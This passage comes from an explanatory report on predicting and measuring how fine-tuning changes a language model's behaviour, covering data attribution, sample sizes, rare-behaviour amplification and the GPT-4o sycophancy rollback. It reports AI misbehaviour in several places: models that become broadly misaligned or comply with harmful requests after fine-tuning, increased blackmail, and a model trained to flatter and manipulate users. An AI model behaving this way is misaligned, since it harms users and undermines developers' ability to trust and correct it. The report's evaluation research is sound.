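where $\mathbf 1$ means that every example has weight 1 and the derivatives are taken at that point. If two examples have derivatives of 0.002 and -0.005, removing both should raise the loss by 0.003.

The derivatives are hard to calculate because an example affects the model at the step where it appears, and every later step builds on the result. Older methods approximate this chain of effects. MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through the recorded run to find how a small change at each step would have affected the final loss.

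Ilyas and Engstrom checked the predictions by removing random sets of examples and retraining. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the method puts all the retrained models in the right order. When they removed 1% of the data, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

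The no-change forecast predicts the same loss for every set, so it can't rank them. If 0.97 were an ordinary correlation, the best straight-line prediction would have a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.97^2}\approx0.24$ times the spread of the actual losses. It would remove about three-quarters of the error that comes from ignoring which examples are missing.

The predictions got worse as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line approximation holds only near the original dataset. Removing 1% at random is also a mild change. Google DeepMind increased blackmail by using Gemini's answers on 89 of 10,000 prompts, and Ilyas and Engstrom didn't test whether MAGIC could predict the effect of such carefully chosen examples. They predicted the loss on individual questions rather than how often a behaviour occurs.

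### Why MAGIC needs a fixed seed

MAGIC's accuracy depends on keeping everything except the data the same, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the model were retrained with a new seed as well as different data, the change in data would explain only part of the difference in loss.

Suppose that removing different sets of examples changes the loss with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that changing the seed does so with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even a perfect prediction of the effect of the data would then have a correlation of only

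$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.01^2+0.05^2}}\approx0.20$$

with the results of runs that each use a new seed. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by predicting what would have happened to one particular model. To predict the average effect of a change in the data, a developer can repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results.

Even with a fixed seed, training can be too chaotic for MAGIC, which requires small changes in the example weights to have smooth effects. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred steps of ordinary training first was enough to make the part under study smooth. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are far more stable than new ones, so MAGIC should be well suited to fine-tuning.

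The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training and covers only one test question, so a safety test with 500 questions would need 500 calculations. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute needed by going back through the run for a weighted mixture of questions instead of a single one. A few well-chosen mixtures are enough to estimate the effects on every question. On an image classifier and a 92-million-weight language model, this was more accurate than other methods given the same compute. It still requires a fixed seed and a finished run to start from.

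### Which kinds of prediction each method delivers

A forecast can be about whether the rate of a behaviour will change, in which direction, by how much, or how much repeated runs will differ. The table shows what the evidence so far supports for each method.

| Method | Whether it changes | Direction | Size | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Missed emergent misalignment | For familiar kinds of data | No | No |
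| Prompting a language model for a forecast | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | No | No |
| Four numbers with logistic regression | Better than no change | Increases only | No | No |
| Training examples in the prompt | Misses broad effects | Misses broad effects | No | No |
| Training a model to imitate its fine-tuned versions | For guessable patterns | For guessable patterns | For guessable patterns | No |
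| Adding the data's average activations | Often | Increases only | Unreliable | No |
| Trait directions | For chosen traits | For chosen traits | Only relative to earlier runs | No |
| Short trial run | Unless the change comes late | Unless the change comes late | For task scores | Only with several seeds |
| MAGIC | For small removals | For small removals | For small removals | Only if repeated for several seeds |

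Memorisation prediction is among the most accurate methods, but it predicts only the repetition of training text. The table leaves out predictions from prompt activations, which still need answers from the fine-tuned model.

The last column is nearly empty because most of these methods don't take the seed as an input. For now, a developer who wants to know how much the results vary between seeds has to fine-tune the model several times.

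## How many trials a prediction needs

The claim a developer wants to make determines how many runs they need and how many tests of each run. Fine-tuning experiments contain four kinds of trial, or independent observation, and thousands of one kind don't make up for having only one or two of another.

| Trial | What differs from one to the next | What many of them can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | The random draw of tokens | How often this model does something on this prompt |
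| Prompt | The question | How often this model does it on questions of this sort |
| Run | The random seed | How models fine-tuned from this base on this data tend to behave |
| Base model | The starting point | Whether the result holds for other bases |

Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, and the procedure that produced it. A safety test just before release evaluates an artifact. If the travel company has already picked the model it will ship, it needs to test that model on many prompts, but it doesn't need further training runs. A forecast made before training is about the procedure, because the model doesn't exist yet. Checking that forecast takes several training runs.

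### Why more answers can't replace more runs

Suppose the company fine-tunes $R$ models with different seeds and collects $n$ answers from each, every answer to a different random prompt. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true rate between runs, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of single answers within a run. The variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Rn},$$

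and its square root is the standard error. Collecting more answers per run shrinks only the second term.

If the models invent refund rules in about 20% of answers, the standard deviation for single answers is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}=0.4$, or 40 percentage points. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 10 points.

| Runs | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
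| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 |

Ten runs with 100 answers each give an estimate about three times as precise as one run with 10,000 answers, with only a tenth as many answers in total. The single run would also look more precise than it is, because an error bar calculated from its answers alone would be only 0.4 points and would leave out the variation between runs.

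If a run costs as much as $c$ answers, the best number of answers per run is $(\sigma_w/\sigma_b)\sqrt{c}$. With $\sigma_w/\sigma_b=4$ and $c=10{,}000$, that is $4\times100=400$. Beyond that, the company would do better to put the money towards another run.

### Prompts, paraphrases and judges

In practice, testers usually put the same prompts to every model and sample several answers to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out what the extra answers are worth. With $P$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of one model's average score is

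$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's true rate on a prompt and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single answers to prompt $i$. In Miller's example, the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per prompt instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of prompts.

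Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompts either, if every run uses the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that error bars based on the spread between repeated runs on one set of questions leave out this uncertainty completely.

Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large when it was calculated correctly, allowing for related questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 180 prompts to test whether models decline to expand their own resources. The prompts were six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so Kaplan counted them as 30 trials when calculating error bars.

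Most testers have another language model judge the answers, which adds error too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also allowed for choices such as the judge and the wording of its instructions. Kaplan found that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, but measured this by having the same judge score the same answers twice, which doesn't capture disagreement between judges. When one judge scores both the base and the fine-tuned model, a constant bias should mostly cancel out.

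Comparing the two models on the same prompts removes other noise in the same way. If $A$ and $B$ are their scores on a prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

so the comparison becomes more precise the more the models agree about which prompts are hard. Wang gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems. Comparing two models' overall scores can detect a difference of about 11 points. Comparing them problem by problem, and averaging many answers to each, can detect 2 to 4 points.

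Pairing should work especially well for a base model and its fine-tuned version because they are so similar. It can also make sampling more answers very useful. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as the randomness of the answers did. However, even a very precise comparison covers only those two models, and a new seed could give a different result.

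### When nothing goes wrong

Testers often see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a streak at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the 95% upper bound. Because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$, it is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Here is the exact bound when the trials are runs and a failure is a run that ends in a bad model:

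| Clean runs | Share of runs that could still be bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Most experiments on fine-tuning large models have five or fewer runs per condition, which is too few to rule out a bad outcome that happens a third of the time. Among the 100 copies of BERT, 12 belonged to a group that generalised worse. Five runs would miss a group of that size 53% of the time ($0.88^5$), and bringing this below 5% would take 24 runs.

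*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, requires only 90% confidence, so about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5%. For large $n$, a single failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

The number of trials needed is more manageable when each trial is a prompt. About 300 prompts without a failure are enough to put a model's failure rate below 1%, and 30,000 to put it below 1 in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defends such clean results against critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. In Kaur's example, 520 clean prompts, the size of one popular benchmark, favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. But they favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Reaching even 10 to 1 for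 those lower rates would take about 4,600 clean prompts.

Even if a model fails once in 520 prompts, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times.

These calculations all require independent trials that resemble real use. Five hundred rewordings of one request don't count as 500 prompts.

### Telling 1% from 2%

It takes more trials to show that a rate has changed than to show that it is low. Testers usually want a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. These standards correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. To tell rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each model must then give about

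$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers. For 1% and 2%, this is

$$\frac{7.84\times(0.0099+0.0196)}{0.01^2}\approx2{,}300.$$

With 500 answers per model, a tester would detect the doubling only about one time in four. Large changes are much easier to detect, and about 100 answers per model are enough to tell 1% from 10%.

The smallest change that a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Kaplan calculated this change for each test. With 30 questions about self-interest, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. With 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. If a test like that shows "no significant change", compliance with harmful requests could still have risen by 10 points.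 A developer who wants to confirm a forecast of no change should therefore report the largest change consistent with the data.

Kaplan also compared each model with itself, by sampling its answers twice. Two of the 40 comparisons on self-interest showed a significant difference. That is what a 5% false-alarm rate should produce, so the error bars seem to be about the right size.

False alarms add up when researchers make many comparisons. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours in eight base models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, which makes up to 832 comparisons. Testing all 832 separately at the 5% level would give about 42 false alarms if no behaviour had changed. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates sample sizes like the ones above.

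### How the choice of questions changes the rate

The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Both figures are correct, because they are averages over different sets of prompts.

Reporting only the questions with the highest rates can easily produce a gap like this. If eight of 48 questions have a misalignment rate of 26% and the other 40 have a rate of 2%, the average is 6%, but reporting only the top eight gives 26%. Sampling more answers wouldn't bring that figure down, because the true rate on those eight questions is higher.

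Testers who choose questions after seeing the results tend to pick some that scored high by chance, and those scores will fall on a second try. Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behaviour with a few questions each, picked the two that had shifted most clearly, and wrote new questions for both. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice lowered the rate of aligned answers about self-interest by about 18 points in the first trial and by 12 on the new questions. The interval for the first estimate ran from about 7 to 30 points, so chance alone could explain the difference, but some shrinkage is normal after this kind of selection.

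Selection can also distort a forecast's score. If the base model's rate was near zero on both sets of questions, the no-change forecast was wrong by 20 points on the selected questions and by only 6 on the others. A rival method would therefore look much more useful on the selected questions. The simplest way to guard against this is to choose the questions before training. Otherwise, researchers can use one run to choose questions and another to measure the effect on new questions.

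Test settings also matter. One of Kaplan's models was trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful. When it could reason before answering, its self-interest score differed by about 1 point from that of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points. More trials with reasoning on would have made the 1-point estimate more precise, but would not have revealed the larger difference.

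### What two seeds can show

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned almost all of their 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. When both seeds give a significant gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions, as they did for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the effect is probably not limited to one run. Two runs without a gap are much weaker evidence that a model lacks the effect because, by the bound above, up to 78% of its runs could still produce a gap.

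The numbers of models with a significant gap on both seeds, one seed or neither are, on their own, weak evidence that some models are susceptible and others aren't. Seven of the 23 runs, about 30%, had a significant gap. If every model had the same 30% chance on each of two runs, we would expect about one model to have a significant gap on both seeds, five on one seed and six on neither. The actual numbers were two, three and seven. The sizes of the gaps are better evidence, since DeepSeek-V3.1's were far larger than most of the others on both seeds.

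It can take fewer runs to establish the direction of a change than its size. If fine-tuning were equally likely to raise or lower a rate, the rate would rise in all five runs only one time in 32. Five seeds were therefore enough for Fraser and colleagues to establish that fine-tuning made their models more harmful.

Estimating the spread takes many more runs. From three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The top of the interval would be about 32 times the estimate with two runs, and less than twice the estimate with ten. These intervals assume that results follow a bell curve, and would be less reliable if the results were lopsided.

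*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes how this affected the development of a small Turkish language model. Three seeds of one training recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness. That spread is nearly as wide as the range of the last 14 checkpoints, which covered every recipe the developers had tried and scored from 75 to 82. The developers concluded that two seeds "cannot separate a recipe from a lottery" and moved to three. Three is better than two but still very few, judging by Kirouane and Petrocheilos's interval.

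Two seeds are much more useful if researchers repeat them across many pairs of base model and dataset. Half the squared difference between two runs' results estimates the variance between seeds. One such estimate is very imprecise, but the average over 50 pairs is about as good as an estimate from 51 runs of a single pair, provided that the variance is about the same for every pair.

### Correlations need trials too

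Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of pretrained and fine-tuned models question by question and found that the correlation averaged about 0.3 on each of their three question sets. Whether the correlation was statistically significant depended mostly on the number of questions. At the 1% level, none of the 16 comparisons with 24 questions were significant, while six of seven with 320 questions and three of five with 1,414 were.

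With 24 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 0.01 level. The threshold falls to 0.14 with 320 questions and 0.07 with 1,414. The 24-question set therefore had little chance of confirming a correlation of 0.3, and its non-significant result isn't evidence against one.

To find out how many questions would have been enough, convert the correlation $r$ to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

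which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r=0.3$, $z$ is 0.31. The usual standard of 80% power at the 5% level requires $z$ to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8}{0.31}\right)^2+3\approx85.$$

At the stricter 1% level, it would take about 125 questions.

However, significance across 1,414 questions is a finding about one fine-tuned model. It means the pattern would probably also appear on new questions of the same kind. Only five trials bear on whether it would appear with a new base model or dataset.

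### Resampling runs and questions together

An error bar should allow for both the runs and the questions, and the formulas get awkward when every run answers the same questions. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues designed for their 25 pretrained copies of BERT, replaces the formulas with repeated random draws:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
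2. Draw the test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn models on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates how much the result would vary with new models and new examples. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the method first averages over them.

Sellam and colleagues used it to study gender bias. BERT tends to link pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways, and they tried to weaken the link by training on text with the pronouns randomly swapped. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's pronoun associations and the actual share of women and men in 60 occupations. The original models' scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, so comparing one treated model with one untreated model would have shown very little about whether the training reduced bias.

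In their first experiment, they gave each of the 25 models some extra training on the swapped text and compared it with its own earlier version. Bias fell by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001), even though the ranges before and after overlapped. In a paired analysis like this one, each draw uses the same seeds and examples for both versions, so differences between seeds largely cancel out.

The second experiment tested whether it was better to use the swapped text from the start of pretraining. This required 25 new models that had no partners among the old ones, so the researchers had to resample the two groups of seeds separately. The new models' bias was 0.064 lower. The p-value was 0.005 when the researchers resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Resampling only the seeds treats the 60 occupations as fixed, so the improvement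 it supports might not hold for other occupations.

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned versions fits a third design, in which one side is a single fixed model. The method then resamples the fine-tuning runs and the prompts but not the base model. Resampling can't make up for having too few runs, though. With only two, every draw contains the first run twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the result gives very little evidence about what a third run would do.

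### Testing a forecasting method

Each trial of a forecasting method is one pair of base model and dataset. The method forecasts how the model will behave after fine-tuning on the dataset, someone fine-tunes the model, and we check whether the forecast was closer to the actual behaviour than the no-change forecast was.

Some of the evidence for existing methods is thin by this count. The method that adds the data's average activations to the base model beat the no-change forecast in five of eight cases on Qwen3-14B. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. If the method's true success rate is five in eight, confirming that it beats chance would take about 120 independent pairs at the usual 80% power. A method that wins 80% of the time would need about 20 pairs.

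Pairs that share a base or a dataset aren't fully independent. The system that combines four numbers in a logistic regression had 426 test cases, but they came from only five models, and a single fine-tuned model could supply a case for each of several behaviours. A dataset that is unusually easy to forecast will raise the score in many cases at once. Researchers can reduce this problem by resampling whole datasets and whole models, as Kaplan did with whole questions. They should also keep some bases and datasets out of the method's development. Otherwise, the method could succeed by learning which ones tend to cause problems.

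With a fixed budget, it is usually better to spread the runs over many pairs than to repeat a few pairs many times, for the same reason that ten runs with 100 answers each are better than one run with 10,000. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of their 104 pairs, which gives weak evidence about any single pair but is a sensible design for testing a forecasting method. Repeating a few pairs is still useful for measuring the variance between seeds.

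### Making rare behaviour easier to find

If fine-tuning causes a behaviour in one answer out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to find such behaviours with far fewer answers, by exaggerating whatever fine-tuning changed.

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The method calculates the logits of the base and the fine-tuned model and then samples from

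$$\text{logit}_{\text{amplified}}=\text{logit}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\text{logit}_{\text{after}}-\text{logit}_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\alpha$ controls the exaggeration. In terms of probabilities, the new probability of a token is proportional to

$$p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If fine-tuning doubled a token's probability and $\alpha=0.3$, the extra factor is $2^{0.3}\approx1.23$. The software repeats the calculation at every token, so over an answer with 20 such tokens, the factors multiply to 64.

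Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5% was bad. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model gave a harmful answer in about one in 10,000 samples. With $\alpha=0.3$, the rate rose to one in 30, so about 90 samples would probably be enough to find a harmful answer.

The method may also give early warning during training. Goodfire tracked how a small OLMo model responded to one request to say something hurtful over the course of reinforcement learning. Before training, the model refused all 50,000 times; afterwards, it complied about once in 100 times. When training was 5% complete, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. Amplification therefore revealed the direction of the change long before ordinary sampling could. The result comes from one prompt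 and one training run, and the amplified rate was about four times the final rate.

Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common behaviours are, and presents it as a way to detect them rather than measure their frequency. Dividing by a fixed factor won't recover the natural rate. In the medical experiments, amplification made harmful answers between 10 and 300 times more common, and the factor depends on $\alpha$, the length of the answer and how much fine-tuning changed each token. Some of the answers that Goodfire's judge counted as harmful are quite mild, such as advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. When the natural rate is 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would double the measured rate.

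### Recovering the natural rate

Testers can sample from an altered model and still estimate the original model's rate if they correct for the alteration. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They steer a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw $k$ answers $y_i$ from the steered model $q$, and weight each one by how likely the original model $p$ was to produce it:

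$$\hat p_{\text{harm}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 1,000 steered answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is $0.1\times0.001$, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. In principle, the same weighting could convert Goodfire's amplified samples into natural rates, since the software can calculate each answer's probability under both models. The correction becomes unreliable if a few answers have enormous weights, so Angell and colleagues keep the steered model close to the original.

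Estimates like these might improve forecasts from the base model, because they can cover rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Such low rates are common. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. But they found that harmless-looking changes to the wording could shift a request's probability of getting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to others.

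In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the prompts in a test to the much larger number that users will send. They estimate the probability of the behaviour on each test prompt, take the ten highest, and fit a line to how quickly these rise from the tenth to the first. In their model, if $p$ is the probability on the worst prompt (the one most likely to produce the behaviour), $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 5.2 and 3.9, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a probability of about 2%.

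In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, an error that gives false reassurance. The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude.

The method forecasts how one existing model will behave on more prompts of the same kind, so a developer has to apply it to the fine-tuned model itself. It also works only if the worst prompts in the test are milder versions of the worst prompts the model will later receive. It would therefore miss the failure in the travel company's model, which went wrong only on questions about cancelled ferries, unless the test happened to include such a question.

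## When tests of the base can stand in for tests of the fine-tuned model

Few organisations that fine-tune a released model have the resources to repeat every test its developer ran, so they have to decide which of the base model's results still apply. The argument for relying on those results has four premises, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### The premises one at a time

The first premise is that the fine-tuned model is close to its base. A critic can object that this means little until somebody names a measure and a set of prompts. But testers can measure closeness on the prompts of the original safety test, and they can reuse the answers that the base gave. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the two models' probabilities, the total variation distance on a prompt $x$ is

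$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=E_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

so the fine-tuned model only has to assign probabilities to the base's recorded answers. If the average distance is 0.003 and the base failed in 0.5% of answers, the fine-tuned model fails in at most 0.8% on the same prompts, apart from sampling error.

This works best for short answers, such as a choice between options. In long answers, small differences at each token add up, and a harmless change of style can push the distance close to 1. A small distance is good evidence that a result carries over, but a large one isn't evidence of harm.

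The second premise, that closeness implies similar behaviour, is the weakest if closeness means a small change in the weights or brief training. Betley and colleagues trained the same base on the same insecure code, paired with two different sets of requests, and only one resulting model became broadly misaligned. A defender could reply that most fine-tuning doesn't make most behaviours worse. In the tests reported in *Alignment Forecasting*, a forecast of no increase was right about 78% of the time.

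That is a fair reply for one behaviour, but a company releases a model with all its behaviours. If each of 16 behaviours had an independent 22% chance of getting worse, the chance that none did would be $0.78^{16}$, or about 2%. The real chance is probably much higher for an ordinary dataset, because behaviours tend to change together and the datasets in those tests included harmful ones. Even so, the claim that a given behaviour usually doesn't change is much weaker than the claim that no important behaviour changes.

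The third premise is that testers examined the base well enough. An ordinary test can miss rare failures that fine-tuning then makes common. However, thousands of organisations may fine-tune the same model, so its developer can justify far more testing than any one of them could. This is a good argument for testing base models more thoroughly, but extra testing only helps with behaviours that somebody thinks to test and that the base already shows. In Itzhak and colleagues' study, the two base models had no measurable belief bias, but the models fine-tuned from them did.

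The last premise, that the tests cover the conditions that matter, is the easiest to make true. If the travel company will use its model in Greek, it can test the base in Greek before training. But some failures of fine-tuned models appear mainly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and the base may still pass tests that use those prompts. The company should write some prompts in the format of its training examples and test both models on them.

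### Capabilities and tendencies

A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, and a tendency is something it is inclined to do. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the two separately as sources of risk. The capabilities it lists include carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight. The tendencies, which it calls propensities, include discriminatory bias, making things up and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties.

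If the base model has a dangerous capability, it is safest to assume that the fine-tuned model has it too, even if the fine-tuned model fails a test for it. Jain and colleagues found that capabilities that seemed to have disappeared could return after a few steps of further training.

A test that finds the base lacks a capability is less reliable, because the model may have failed only because it wasn't given the right prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, received tweets with a vague instruction to "evaluate" them. It didn't judge whether the tweets were positive or negative, although it could when asked plainly. After fine-tuning on 256 labelled tweets, it made that judgement in response to the vague instruction too.

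How well the skill transferred depended on the labels. Every version of the dataset had the same tweets and the same correct judgements. Some versions used natural labels ("Positive" and "Negative", or 1 and 0), while others used swapped numbers or the arbitrary words "Horizontal" and "Vertical". The model learned the task with all of these labels and could also do it in French. But only the models trained on natural labels ever followed a new instruction to give the opposite of their evaluation.

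If a tester fine-tunes a base on a dangerous task and it still fails, the result is useful, but someone with a better dataset might succeed. The researcher behind the tweet experiment hoped to overturn past capability tests this way but hasn't so far. The EU's Code requires companies that sign it to try hard to bring out a model's capabilities during testing, and fine-tuning is one of its example methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). If a base still fails after a serious attempt to bring out a capability, it probably won't gain that capability from a thousand unrelated examples.

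Even a very small amount of fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a model's tendencies, so a good test result for the base model is only a prediction of how the fine-tuned model will behave.

### Four cases

| Change to the base | Results that may carry over | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Missing capabilities, and typical behaviour on common prompts | A short check of useful abilities, refusals and less common languages |
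| LoRA on 1,000 harmless style examples | Dangerous capabilities, whether found or ruled out by thorough tests | Refusals, made-up facts and anything the new style could affect |
| Further safety training | Dangerous capabilities, as a worst case | All tendencies, including needless refusals and flattery |
| Narrow set of flawed answers | Dangerous capabilities that the base had | Everything else |

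**Compressed copy.** Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16. Simple rounding uses no training examples, so it doesn't steadily push the model towards a new behaviour. If rounding raised the log-odds of an answer by 0.1, a probability of 50% would become 52.5% and one of 0.01% would become about 0.011%, and neither change is likely to matter.

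Larger rounding errors can still damage a model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that random noise in the weights did more harm to models with longer pretraining, so a level of compression that was safe for an older model may not be safe for a newer one. The damage is most likely to show on tasks the base could barely do.

A model fine-tuned on harmless style examples should still be tested, though this is the case where people are most likely to skip testing. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, and some then complied with most harmful requests. Style can also affect content, which is the worry about the travel company's confident staff replies. If another model wrote the examples, it may pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

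Fine-tuning on a thousand examples of friendly phrasing is very unlikely to teach a model chemistry. If thorough tests found that the base model couldn't help someone make a weapon, repeating them after that fine-tuning would probably waste money.

**Further safety training.** If the fine-tuning is further safety training, the base model's test results are roughly a worst case for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute notes that, under the Code, outside evaluators get access to the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures. The capabilities of those versions are a sensible upper limit for a version that has had more safety training.

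Tests of the base model can't stand in for tests of the fine-tuned model's tendencies, because a model that learns to avoid one fault can acquire another, such as refusing harmless requests. Tests of refusal also need prompts unlike those in the safety training. Otherwise they only measure how well the model learned its training examples.

After training on flawed answers, a developer should assume that the base model's results for tendencies no longer hold, even on subjects unrelated to the training data. As with the insecure-code model, a standard refusal test isn't enough. The base's results are still useful for a question-by-question comparison. The training can also weaken useful abilities, so those need checking.

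### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that behaved badly even though the company had tested the updated model directly. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

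The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a flattering answer a score of -1, and each of three changes adds 0.4. Any one change brings the total to -0.6, so training still discourages flattery, but all three together bring it to +0.2, so training encourages flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this problem.

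OpenAI also tested the combined model before release:

- Its offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model.
- Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

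The user trial was probably less independent of the training than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to please people in ways that were bad for them could do very well in the trial.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so staff changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

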